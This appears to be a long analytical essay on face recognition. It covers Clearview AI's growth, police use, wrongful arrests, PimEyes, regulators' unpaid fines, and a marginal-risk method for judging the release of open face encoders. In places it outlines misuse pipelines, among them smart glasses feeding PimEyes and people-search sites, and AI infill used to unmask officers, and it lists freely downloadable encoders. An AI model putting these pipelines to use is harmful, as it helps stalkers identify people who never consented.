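In *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition*, Hill reports that larger companies had built tools like Clearview's years earlier and decided not to release them, though she had expected to find a technical genius behind Clearview. Google had discussed such a tool by 2011, when its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said it was the one technology the company had built and then held back. He worried that a dictator could use it against citizens. At Facebook, engineers fixed a smartphone to the brim of a baseball cap, and it called out the name of whoever the wearer looked at. Hill watched a video of the demonstration, but Facebook never turned the device into a product. She says both companies also bought small startups working on the same thing.

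Hill calls what Clearview did "ethical arbitrage". The company profited from the gap between what the technology allowed and what established companies were willing to do with it. Google and Facebook had reputations to protect and feared that the product might be illegal. Hill told The Verge that Clearview had nothing to lose. She compares it with Uber and Airbnb, which also built their businesses in legal grey areas.

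In Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023), Hill says that technology companies had all agreed nobody should build an app that names strangers. Their restraint lasted several years, which is some evidence that a shared norm can delay a harmful product. But the norm depended on every company that could build such an app following it, and the number of those companies was growing.

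Google withheld its face search product but published the method in the 2015 FaceNet paper by Schroff and colleagues, and OpenFace's developers then built a public version. FaceNet also reduced the storage needed for large galleries, because it produced 128 numbers per face, while earlier networks often produced thousands. At 4 bytes per number, three billion faces take about 48 terabytes with 4,000 numbers each and about 1.5 terabytes with 128. A company that considers a product too dangerous to sell may therefore still publish most of what others need to sell it.

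### From free trials to police departments

Clearview pitched hotels, grocery chains and property companies before it turned to the police, and it gave the app to investors and business owners to try. John Catsimatidis, a billionaire who owns a New York grocery chain, considered using it to identify people stealing ice cream. When his daughter came into a restaurant with a man he did not recognise, he had a waiter photograph the couple and used the app to identify the man. The company's patent application, *Methods for Providing Information About a Person Based on Facial Recognition* (2021), opens by describing people who want to know more about someone they meet through "business, dating, or other relationship".

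Clearview moved into policing through one of these pitches. A security executive who was testing the app for a property company introduced Clearview to his former colleagues at the New York Police Department. *Your Face Belongs to Us* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Hill that shares its title with her book, describes how the app then spread. Any officer could get an account by entering an email address on the website or writing to Ton-That. Officers told colleagues in other units, then in other cities and countries. Supervisors often did not know. In New Zealand, police tried the app without the approval of senior officers or the privacy commissioner. Clearview's welcome emails urged new users to try to reach 100 searches.

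The app spread because it worked better than what the officers had. A financial crimes detective in Gainesville, Florida, signed up for a 30-day trial after reading about it on a mailing list. He had a stack of photographs from cash machines and bank counters that Florida's own system could not match, and Clearview returned one hit after another, Hill said at the University of Virginia's law school. The older systems searched mugshots and sometimes driving licences, while Clearview's gallery included people who had never had contact with the police. Officers also told Hill that it was better at matching people who wore hats or glasses or had turned their heads. Clearview's gallery and encoder were both better than those of the older systems, so the detective's results cannot show which mattered more.

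No outside body had tested the app's accuracy when these officers began using it. Clearview first submitted its algorithm to NIST in October 2021 and ranked among the top ten of about 300 in the test of one-to-one verification. By the end of November 2021 it had also done well in NIST's test of one-to-many identification, which is much closer to how police use the app.

Clearview said at first that it sold only to law enforcement. In early 2020, a data breach exposed a list of 2,200 organisations that had accounts, spread across 27 countries and including many private businesses. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, Clearview agreed to restrict its US sales to government bodies. The company can supply its algorithm without the photographs, for customers to run on their own databases.

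Because every search ran on Clearview's servers, the company could see whose face each customer looked up. When Hill began asking officers to run sample searches, Clearview set an alert on her face, contacted the officers who had uploaded her picture and told them to stop talking to her. For a while it also blocked all results for her. The ability to log and refuse searches can be a safeguard, but Clearview used it to hide its existence from the public.

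### Seventy billion images

Clearview claimed more than three billion images when Hill exposed it in January 2020, and 10 billion in October 2021. By March 2022 it had 20 billion, and 3,100 law enforcement agencies across the US had bought its software, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022). The database had grown to 30 billion images when Hill's book came out in 2023, and to more than 70 billion by 2026. If the company stored 512 numbers for each face, as ArcFace does, 70 billion faces would take about 143 terabytes, which a small company can easily afford to store.

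These are the company's own figures, and they count photographs rather than people. A search for Hill returned about 160 pictures of her, including some she had never seen. In one she was a passer-by in the background, and she recognised herself only by a coat she had bought in Tokyo. If everyone in the gallery had as many pictures as Hill, 30 billion images would cover fewer than 190 million people. Most people have fewer, so the gallery covers more people than that, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

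Use has grown too. Police ran more than a million searches in the United States in 2022 and about twice as many in 2023.

### Investigations it helped and people it put in jail

Clearview's defenders most often cite child abuse cases. In the first that the US Department of Homeland Security solved with it, investigators had found a picture in a Syrian user's account of a man abusing a child. The electrical outlets in the room suggested that it was in the United States, but the investigators had no other lead. Clearview found the man's face in the background of a stranger's Instagram photograph from a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas, where he was selling workout supplements. An investigator called the supplement company and eventually identified him, and police arrested him. A system limited to mugshots and driving licences might well have missed him. The department later bought a subscription.

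Ukraine has used Clearview's software, which the company provides free, to check suspected infiltrators and identify dead soldiers in the war with Russia. Ukrainian agencies had run more than 5,000 searches by April 2022. The country's digital ministry told The Record that it uses the results to tell Russian families about the dead, both to let them collect the bodies and to show Russians the war's toll. Some observers found the second purpose disturbing. In Florida, a defence lawyer used the software to find a witness to a car crash, and prosecutors dropped a vehicular homicide charge against the lawyer's client.

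These cases show that a very large gallery can solve problems that smaller ones can't, but not how often, because Clearview and its customers choose which cases to publicise and nobody publishes the number of failed searches. Some of the advertising was also wrong. Clearview told police departments that it had helped solve a New York case, but the city's police said it had played no part, according to BuzzFeed News.

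The errors are easier to check because the people harmed went to lawyers and reporters. Police in Georgia pulled over Randall Reed, a Black man from Atlanta, the day after Thanksgiving and arrested him on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Detectives there were looking for men who had bought designer handbags with a stolen credit card, and had run a picture from a shop's security camera through Clearview. Reed spent about a week in jail. His lawyer obtained the footage from one of the shops, Reed sent photographs and a video of his face to the police, and they dropped the charges.

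In March 2026, news organisations reported that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had relied on a Clearview match to arrest a Tennessee woman for bank fraud with a fake military ID, and had her extradited. She had never been to North Dakota, and records showed that she was shopping in Tennessee when the fraud took place.

Both people lived far from the crime, so a state's mugshot database would probably not have contained either of them. A gallery drawn from the whole web can return a lookalike from anywhere in the country. The detectives could have cleared both people by asking whether they had been in the state that day. Miami's assistant police chief says his force treats a match only as a lead, which is the right rule, but the software cannot enforce it.

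The number of wrongful arrests made after a face search is unknown. When Miami police identified a protester with Clearview in 2020, the arrest report mentioned only "investigative means", and the defendant's lawyer did not know about the search. People who are wrongly accused after a face search are unlikely to be counted if they never learn about it.

### PimEyes and the smart-glasses demonstration

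PimEyes is a face search engine that anyone can use. It runs its own recognition software on about 2.5 billion photographs from the open web, excluding social media. Users can upload a face and see matching pictures for free, but a subscription of about $30 a month shows where the pictures come from and allows 25 searches a day. PimEyes tells users to search only for themselves but does not check. Hill tried it on colleagues who had agreed, and it found a reporter wearing a Covid mask and another in glasses and a hat. In GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*, a journalist searched for herself, and in less than a minute PimEyes found her in the background of someone else's television interview.

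One frequent PimEyes user told Hill that he searched the faces of women who performed in pornography under aliases, looking for ordinary photographs that would lead him to their real names. He identified one woman through her high school's pictures on Flickr. When he tired of this, he searched for nude photographs of the women on his Facebook friend list. None of the women had any way to know about his searches. PimEyes lets people ask for their pictures to be removed from the results, as Hill did for her five-year-old daughter, but this helps only people who have heard of the site.

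In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's smart glasses to PimEyes. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a computer program extracted faces from the stream. PimEyes found web pages showing the same face, a large language model inferred the person's name from those pages, and a people-search website supplied a home address and phone number. The students tried it on strangers on the Boston subway. They kept their code private and published instructions for opting out of the services they had used.

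The students did not need their own face encoder because PimEyes provided both the encoder and the gallery. Clearview had a similar product in development, and Hill has tried glasses that run its app. The students showed that two undergraduates could assemble the same thing from products sold to the public.

### Crowd footage and lists of officials

Hobby projects rely much more on open software. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, a student in the Washington area took 827 videos that people had posted to Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters. He used open-source face detection and recognition software to extract the faces and group pictures of the same person so that he could remove duplicates. He then published about 6,000 faces on a website called Faces of the Riot. The site gave no names, so identification depended on visitors recognising someone they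 knew. Police searched for rioters with Clearview, which could identify a face immediately.

Some activists now use these tools against officials. In June 2025, the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that identifies Los Angeles police officers. Its gallery contains more than 9,000 staff photographs that the city had released under public records law. The encoder runs in the visitor's browser, so the visitor's picture never leaves their device, and everyone who opens the page receives the weights. A hosted recognition service could have refused to support the project, but McDonald did not need anyone's permission. The gallery is also small and made up of posed portraits, which suits a public encoder well.

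Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, publishes the names of US immigration officers, many of whom wear masks at work. He said in August 2025 that his volunteers had identified at least 20 of them by filling in the covered part of the face with an AI tool and searching for the resulting image with PimEyes. Because the generated chin and mouth are guesses, a match to that image is much weaker evidence than a match to a photograph, and a volunteer who trusts it may name the wrong person.

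Officials have better face search tools than citizens, who can use free encoders to identify officers from a list. The Department of Homeland Security can use Clearview to search for a citizen among 70 billion pictures. From January 2026, it ran surveillance operations against groups opposed to the government's immigration policy, and used Clearview to compile photo dossiers of activists.

The table sorts these systems by the source of their recognition software.

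| System | Recognition software | Gallery | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Its own encoder, developed from published papers and open-source code | 3 billion scraped images in 2020, more than 70 billion by 2026 | Both: open origins, now a commercial service |
| PimEyes | Its own private software | About 2.5 billion images from the open web | Commercial service |
| Harvard students' glasses, 2024 | PimEyes | PimEyes's images | Commercial service |
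| Faces of the Riot, 2021 | Open-source software | Faces from 827 Parler videos, without names | Open weights |
| Los Angeles police website, 2025 | An encoder that runs in the browser | More than 9,000 official portraits | Open weights |
| Identification of masked immigration officers, 2025 | PimEyes, after an AI tool filled in the face | PimEyes's images | Commercial service |

### How much open weights contributed

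Critics of open release cite Clearview more often than any other case, but it supports them less directly than it seems to. Hill's reporting establishes that shared papers and code let Ton-That, an inexperienced founder, get started, but not that he used published weights. He also needed billions of photographs that websites had left easy to copy, investors' money and a willingness to sell what Google and Facebook would not. Without any one of these, the encoder would have identified nobody. But the photographs were already online and Ton-That was already looking for a product, so easier access to the software may well have decided the timing.

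The glasses and the search for immigration officers are even weaker evidence about releasing weights, because the people involved used a company's recognition service. Withholding a new encoder would not have stopped them. It might have mattered if PimEyes had started from public models, but that is unknown because the company keeps its software private.

Open weights made the clearest difference in the two smallest projects. A student with no budget and an artist with a public website could run recognition for free and without a supplier's approval. Both had ready-made collections of faces, and neither needed the accuracy required to search billions of faces. A stalker with a folder of photographs from a university or workplace is in the same position.

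A stalker who runs a downloaded encoder on a laptop would rarely appear in a list of known cases, because doing so creates no account and leaves no log on anyone else's server. Clearview's customers came to light through public records requests and a data breach, and the hobby projects became known because their makers published them. The small number of documented cases of abuse with open weights is therefore weak evidence that such abuse is rare.

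## Why the harm is hard to reverse

The harm from face search could continue after any decision to stop it, for four reasons. People cannot replace a face, a voice or a walk. Galleries keep growing, and better encoders make old photographs searchable. Agencies sign contracts for the tool and get used to relying on it. People who expect to be identified may stop going to protests, clinics or meetings. Clearview AI is the best test of these claims, because Kashmir Hill exposed it in January 2020 and regulators and courts on three continents have acted against it since.

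### A face is not a password

A customer can make a stolen password useless by choosing a new one, but a person whose photograph is in a gallery can't replace their face. Deleting the embedding achieves little while anyone keeps the picture, because the encoder can recompute the embedding in a fraction of a second.

Faces do age, which limits the comparison. In *Longitudinal Study of Automatic Face Recognition* (2018), Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain used police photographs of repeat offenders to measure how similarity scores fall as the time between two pictures grows. Commercial software still recognised 99% of people at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 when the pictures were about six years apart. An old picture therefore becomes less useful only slowly, and most people appear in newer ones before it stops working.

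The argument is weaker for voice and weakest for gait. Speaker encoders have error rates several times higher on telephone recordings, and many gait encoders fail when a person wears a different coat or the camera is unfamiliar. These weaknesses may protect people only temporarily, because footage recorded today may still exist when someone trains a better encoder.

### Old photographs become searchable

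A student who put a party photograph online in 2009 could expect only people who knew her to recognise her. Face search later let strangers find her name from the same photograph. It also turned the Florida detective's unmatched bank photographs into leads.

Stored video also becomes more useful as recognition software improves. Given the improvement Hom and colleagues measured, an operator that kept its 2015 footage could search it again with newer software and expect to find most of the enrolled people the first search missed.

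Taking a picture offline does not necessarily remove it from a gallery. Hill reported in 2020 that Clearview kept images it had already copied even after their owners deleted them. Clearview says its gallery has grown more than twentyfold since then. Deleting a gallery is technically easy, but someone with power over its owner has to order it.

### Fines that regulators cannot collect

The table lists the main actions against Clearview. European regulators acted under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which also covers some companies based outside the EU.

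| Place | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | €20 million fine and deletion order, October 2022; €5.2 million more for not complying | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million fine, July 2022 | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| Italy | €20 million fine, 2022 | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, September 2024, with up to €5.1 million more if violations continued | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
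| Austria | Order to erase one complainant's data, May 2023 | Criminal complaint filed in October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Fine of more than £7.5 million and deletion order, May 2022 | Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal in October 2026 |
| Illinois | Settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), May 2022 | In force |
| United States | Class-action settlement, approved March 2025 | Appeal court set the approval aside in July 2026 |

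The four EU countries' fines total about €96 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid none of it. The company has no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty requires American authorities to collect such fines. Greece sent its notice through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company and did not expect payment.

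Fines are slow to collect even from companies like Google and Meta, which have Irish subsidiaries that a court can reach. Ireland's regulator has levied about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine first, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said the company could not delete French residents' data because a public photograph does not show where someone lives. Clearview would indeed need to learn more about each person to decide whom to delete, but it could still remove pictures copied from French websites. It also told Hamburg's data protection authority that it had deleted certain data, so it can act on individual cases.

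Regulators have looked for other ways to apply pressure. The Dutch authority has investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed its complaint under a criminal provision of Austrian data protection law. If prosecutors take it up, executives could face jail, particularly if they travel to Europe.

Britain is the one European country where Clearview has challenged a regulator's fine in court. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that in October 2025. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the Court of Appeal must now decide whether Clearview monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, or at least does work related to its customers' monitoring. If only the customers do the monitoring, the court must also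 decide whether serving foreign governments puts the company outside the law's scope. Clearview also argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This objection to deletion becomes stronger as a mixed gallery grows.

### What the American cases left in place

The ACLU settlement changed Clearview's business more than any European fine did. It permanently barred the company from giving most private parties access to its database and gave Illinois residents a way to opt out. It also stopped sales to state and local police in Illinois for five years, until May 2027. Federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), kept their access, as Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* points out. U.S. police searches of the database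 roughly doubled in the year after the settlement.

The class action against Clearview covered everyone in the United States whose face is in its gallery. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the lawyers accepted a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at a January 2024 valuation. The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold, or a court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of its revenue since the settlement's approval. All eight original class representatives refused to agree, and the lead lawyers replaced them. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

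The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the deal in effect required people to endorse the activity they were suing over, because they would receive more if Clearview searched more faces. On 13 July 2026 a federal appeal court set aside the approval on the narrower ground that nobody had negotiated for the people who would have received the fewest shares. Residents of Illinois would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

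The appeal court was willing to accept a settlement that left Clearview's face database running. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, reasoned that the company was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and that a trial might have used up its assets before it paid anyone. He noted the lower court's finding that the database had helped to solve crimes and exonerate people, and left the wider judgment to legislators. A new settlement could therefore again pay people without removing them from the database. Clearview has extended its opt-out to other states when new privacy laws required it, which suggests that statutes affect its conduct more than lawsuits for damages do. A separate California case is due before a jury on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

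### How agencies come to depend on the tool

ICE's contracts grew while these cases were in court. In September 2024 it placed an order worth up to about $1.1 million. USAspending (2025), the federal government's spending database, lists a follow-on award dated 5 September 2025 that committed $3.75 million and could reach $9.225 million. The stated purposes are identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases and investigating assaults on officers.

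Customs and Border Protection described its purposes more broadly. After two smaller orders in 2025, it agreed in February 2026 to pay $225,000 for a year's access. FedScoop reports that this buys 15 licences for intelligence staff at the National Targeting Center. The contract describes their work as "tactical targeting" and "strategic counter-network analysis". Those terms could cover searches for almost anyone connected to a person of interest, whereas a child abuse investigator searches for one offender or victim.

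Staff sometimes start using the software before their agency has bought it. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases without competitive bidding. Police officers had done much the same with free trials. By the time a lawyer or privacy officer reviews the tool, staff can point to cases that depend on it.

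ICE agents scan faces in the street with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, and people cannot refuse the scan. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports that the agency wants to give its face recognition tool to thousands of police officers. If it does, many more departments will resist a later decision to withdraw the tool.

These contracts show growth, but they are weaker evidence that agencies cannot stop using the technology. The sums are small for federal agencies, and Customs and Border Protection could let its one-year contract lapse. Any dependence comes from staff habits, open cases and the fear of missing an offender.

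### Whether people stay away

Surveillance can change behaviour even if nobody runs a search. Researchers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because people who stay at home leave no record of why. Much of the evidence concerns online surveillance.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) compared monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by about 20%, and the earlier upward trend turned into a decline. This suggests that people did not quickly return to their old habits. But Penney had only total page views, so he could not tell who had stopped reading or why.

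In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some of them a reminder that the government might monitor their online activity. Among people who thought such monitoring was justified, those who saw the reminder were less willing to voice opinions they believed to be unpopular. Random assignment strengthens the evidence that the reminder caused this, but Stoycheff measured what people said they would do after reading about a fictional news event.

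In 2019, the London Policing Ethics Panel surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners about live face recognition. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police used it. People often misjudge their own future behaviour, so the actual share may be lower.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined data on the Chinese government's purchases of face recognition technology with records of protests. It used the weather as a source of variation, because people protest more on fine days. Good weather led to less unrest where the government had bought more of the technology than where it had bought less. The study can't distinguish people who stayed at home out of fear from people whom police identified and stopped, and its findings may not apply in countries where courts protect protesters.

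The evidence makes it likely that some people avoid places where they expect to be identified, and that young people are more likely to do so. It does not show how many people do this, or how long the effect would last after the cameras came down. None of these studies looked at clinics or support groups.

### The case for banning it

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued for a ban on facial recognition in their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. Faces are hard to hide or change, governments and companies already hold huge collections of named photographs, and the cameras are already in place. A government that wanted to track people by fingerprint would have to build most of this infrastructure first. Hartzog and Selinger expect limited uses to expand once the system exists, because each new use costs little and the public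 is used to the last one. They think rules on warrants or accuracy would help normalize the technology. They later rejected consent as a solution, because one person's agreement helps build a system that also exposes other people.

Luke Stark objects to the technique itself in *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI* (2019). Software that turns faces into numbers gives institutions a way to sort people by physical features, and he argues that this invites racial classification whatever its designers intend. Stark would treat face recognition like plutonium, which has a few legitimate uses under strict control. His argument, like da Hora's, would still apply even if the encoder were perfectly accurate.

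Defenders first point to investigations, such as the child abuse case that Homeland Security solved using the background of a stranger's photograph. Miami's assistant police chief said in 2023 that his force used Clearview about 450 times a year and that it had helped solve several murders. A ban would leave some of these cases unsolved, though nobody can say how many.

They also propose regulating uses. After a face search led them to wrongfully arrest Robert Williams, Detroit police agreed in 2024 not to arrest anyone on a search result alone. Such a rule works when a court can supervise a known police force. It does less to stop an agency from using its searches for new purposes. Homeland Security's dossiers on activists are the kind of expansion that Hartzog and Selinger predicted.

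Better encoders make fewer errors, as NIST's tests show, which means fewer wrongful arrests at a given gallery size. This answers only part of the case for a ban, because better encoders also make it easier to correctly identify a protester or a woman on a train, which is the harm that Hartzog and Selinger care about most.

The case for a ban is strongest against searches of large galleries of people who never agreed to be in them. It is weak against phones that check their owner's face, which need no gallery of strangers. The same encoder can be used for both, so a ban on only one use has to apply to operators.

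### Where people have reversed it

Facebook carried out the largest known deletion of face templates, which are stored embeddings. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would stop recognising faces in users' photographs and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It had already agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law. One company controlled all the templates, courts could order it to pay damages, and its advertising business did not depend on suggesting names for photographs. Even so, the reversal was incomplete, because Meta kept the underlying software and users' photographs. In 2024 it began matching faces again to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' pictures.

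San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019, and several American cities followed. The San Francisco police were not using it at the time, so the ban did not change how they worked. Bans have been harder to keep where police wanted to use the technology. New Orleans passed one in 2020 and loosened it in 2022, after a rise in violent crime. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

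Clearview has stopped selling in Canada, the EU, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Authorities there could enforce the law against its customers even when they couldn't enforce it against the company. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the app, and the Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations could face heavy penalties for using it. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the national police had broken the law. These measures ended sales, but police in the United States can still search for residents' faces.

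In 2023, after false matches in Rite Aid's shops, the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected. The regulator could identify Rite Aid and enforce the order against it, which it could not do with a stalker running a downloaded face recognition model at home.

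## Estimating what one more release adds

A lasting harm counts against a new release only to the extent that the release adds to it. OpenFace has been online since 2015, so anyone who wants to can already search a folder of portraits. The developer of another face encoder therefore has to estimate the release's marginal risk, which is how much the encoder would add to what people can do with existing tools.

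### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for estimating what one more release adds. They wrote it for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, and based it on how computer security specialists analyse threats. The steps are easiest to follow through one case, that of the man who wants to find out the name of a woman he saw at a student party and has the profile pictures of her 500 classmates.

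The developer first specifies who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. One example is a man with a laptop, a small gallery and no contract with a vendor. An intelligence agency with cameras on drones needs a separate analysis, because a model that gives the man nothing new may help the agency a lot.

The next step is to describe the risk that exists without the new model. The man can already run a free encoder on the 500 pictures, or pay PimEyes about $30 for a month of searches.

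Then the developer lists existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a model that writes such messages adds less danger than it seems to. Face search has no such filter. The university could put its profile pictures behind a login, PimEyes will remove the woman's pictures if she asks, and stalking is a crime in many countries, but nothing blocks a search the man runs on his own laptop.

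The fourth step is to estimate how much risk the release adds to this background. A public encoder already returns the wrong person in only about one in twenty searches of a gallery this small. A better one might cut that to one in a hundred, which hardly changes what the man can do. Kapoor and colleagues also allow other baselines, such as the same model offered as a hosted service. The release adds more risk compared with a hosted service, because the developer can no longer log or refuse requests. But they warn against assuming that a hosted service is safe. Clearview blocked searches for Kashmir Hill, which shows that a host may use its controls for its own benefit.

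The developer then asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. Defences often improve once a threat appears, and foundation models sometimes help to build them. Defences against face recognition are less likely to improve. Two of the few things a person can do on their own are to cover their face or turn away from the camera, and developers train new encoders to recognise people who do so, as Clearview did.

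The last step is to write down the assumptions and uncertainties. For recognition models the biggest unknown is how much private misuse already happens.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They also analysed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers and defenders have used such tools for years and defenders have better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators run on a laptop, users can tune them to depict a particular person, and victims have few defences. Recognition models resemble the flaw-finding tools in that free versions have existed for a decade, but their targets, like the victims of fake images, are individuals who can do little about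 it.

The method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, or cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### What anyone can already download

The table lists widely used free software for recognising people. SpeechBrain and WeSpeaker are toolkits for speech and speaker recognition.

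| Software | What it provides | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| dlib | A general toolkit with a face encoder from 2017 | Boost for the code; the weights are in the public domain |
| face_recognition | A simple Python interface to dlib's encoder | MIT |
| DeepFace | A Python package that downloads and runs several face encoders | MIT for the code; each encoder keeps its own licence |
| InsightFace | Face detectors and ArcFace encoders in ready-made packs | MIT for the code; non-commercial research only for the weights |
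| AdaFace | Face encoders that adjust their training to image quality | MIT |
| SpeechBrain and WeSpeaker | Speaker encoders, including ECAPA-TDNN | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenGait | Gait encoders and the code to train them | Academic use only |

The Boost, MIT and Apache licences allow commercial use. The restrictions on InsightFace's weights and on OpenGait matter to a company that a rights holder could sue, but not to a stalker.

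More than 50,000 people have starred (bookmarked) face_recognition on GitHub. Download counts don't reliably show how many people use it, because automated systems download the same package every time they rebuild a program, while one copy can serve a whole company. For estimating marginal risk, the number of users matters less than the fact that a newcomer can install several packages like it in minutes.

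The packages are also fast. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that a common encoder design processes over 1,400 faces a second on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, ten million faces take about two hours, not counting the time to find and crop them.

Withdrawing a released model or dataset rarely removes it from circulation. MS-Celeb-1M's creators took down the collection of celebrity photographs because the people pictured had not consented. But Deng and colleagues had already published a cleaned version, and researchers still test encoders trained on it.

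Without a face encoder to download, people could still adapt a general vision model. The survey gives average accuracy on five tests of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. CLIP, a general image-and-text model from OpenAI, scored 82.6% with no training on the task and 90.8% after fine-tuning on photographs of 1,000 people. A network trained from scratch on the same photographs scored 70.0%, and an encoder trained on 4.2 million images scored 95.7%. Someone with a modest set of labelled faces can therefore get a usable encoder for a small gallery.

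Public software often performs worse for newcomers than in published benchmarks. *FairDeFace* (2025), a study of methods for disguising faces in photographs, simulated an attacker who tries the encoders in the DeepFace package and picks the best. The best was ArcFace, which accepted 84% of same-person pairs, but only at a threshold that also accepted 10% of pairs of different people from the same demographic group. VGG-Face, an older encoder, accepted 68%. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the encoders accepted too few genuine pairs to be useful. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had reported much better results.

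When people get worse results from a face recognition model than its developers report, a likely cause is how they prepare the images before the encoder processes them. InsightFace's *Choosing a Face Recognition Model* calls mismatched preprocessing by far the most common reason that people cannot reproduce InsightFace's figures. Releasing an encoder that is no more accurate than existing ones, but has good detection, alignment and thresholds built in, may therefore add real risk by helping unskilled users get better results, and a comparison of benchmark scores would miss this.

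### Public and commercial models on the same tests

Free encoders come close to the best commercial ones in some tests and fall well short in others, so one more release could still add something.

NIST's one-to-one test runs algorithms from universities and companies on the same private photographs. The *50 Years* survey compares vendors' results since January 2022 with those of an encoder trained on WebFace42M, a public collection of 42 million images of two million people. That encoder was competitive, but the best vendors beat it. The survey suggests possible reasons, including larger private datasets, unpublished methods and better engineering of the whole system. Vendors can also combine several encoders in one product.

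*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) compares seven open encoders with a commercial system that forensic examiners use. Geradts, at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, tested them on 4,991 computer-generated people, shown in everyday scenes, blurred security-camera stills and simulated video. His measure, Cllr, reflects how much a system's scores would mislead someone weighing them as evidence. A perfect system would score 0, and one that gave no information would score 1. The table shows the commercial system and three of the open encoders.

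| System | Edited photographs | Security-camera stills | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| KP-RPE, open, 2024 | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.362 |
| Commercial forensic system | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| AdaFace (transformer, 4.2 million images), open | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.406 |
| ArcFace (4.2 million images), open | 0.141 | 0.166 | 0.435 |

The best open encoder beat the commercial system on photographs and stills and nearly matched it on video. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the open encoder missed 44.5% of genuine pairs on video and the commercial system missed 44.0%. But the comparison covers only one commercial product, and generated faces vary less than real ones.

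All the systems also made more false matches for the same groups. On stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for people of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean appearance, and very rare for Europeans. Geradts found the same general pattern in real photographs, although the position of East Asian faces varied. KP-RPE was the most accurate encoder on stills, but on video it had the largest gap between groups in how far its scores overstated the evidence. A developer therefore can't assume a more accurate release will spread wrongful accusations more evenly.

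InsightFace publishes free encoders and sells better ones. It says that at a false match rate of one in a million, its paid models miss between a fifth and a half as many genuine matches as its strongest free pack. On masked, turned or low-resolution faces, it reports miss rates of roughly 5–8% for the free pack and 1–2% for the paid models. InsightFace ran these tests itself and has a commercial interest in the results, but they fit the other evidence that commercial systems seem to outperform free ones at strict thresholds. At Geradts's threshold of one in 1,000, a search of ten million people would wrongly match about 10,000 of them. That error rate is workable for an examiner comparing two photographs, but not for a border agency.

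InsightFace likewise recommends its free server pack to customers with galleries of up to a few hundred thousand people, and its paid models for larger galleries or stricter thresholds. If a developer published weights as good as the paid models, the man with 500 profile pictures would gain almost nothing. The main beneficiary would be an operator that has a gallery of a million people and that no vendor would supply.

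### When the technology is already out

Developers often defend a release by saying that the technology is already available. If others can get the same capability elsewhere, keeping a model closed disadvantages honest users without protecting anyone.

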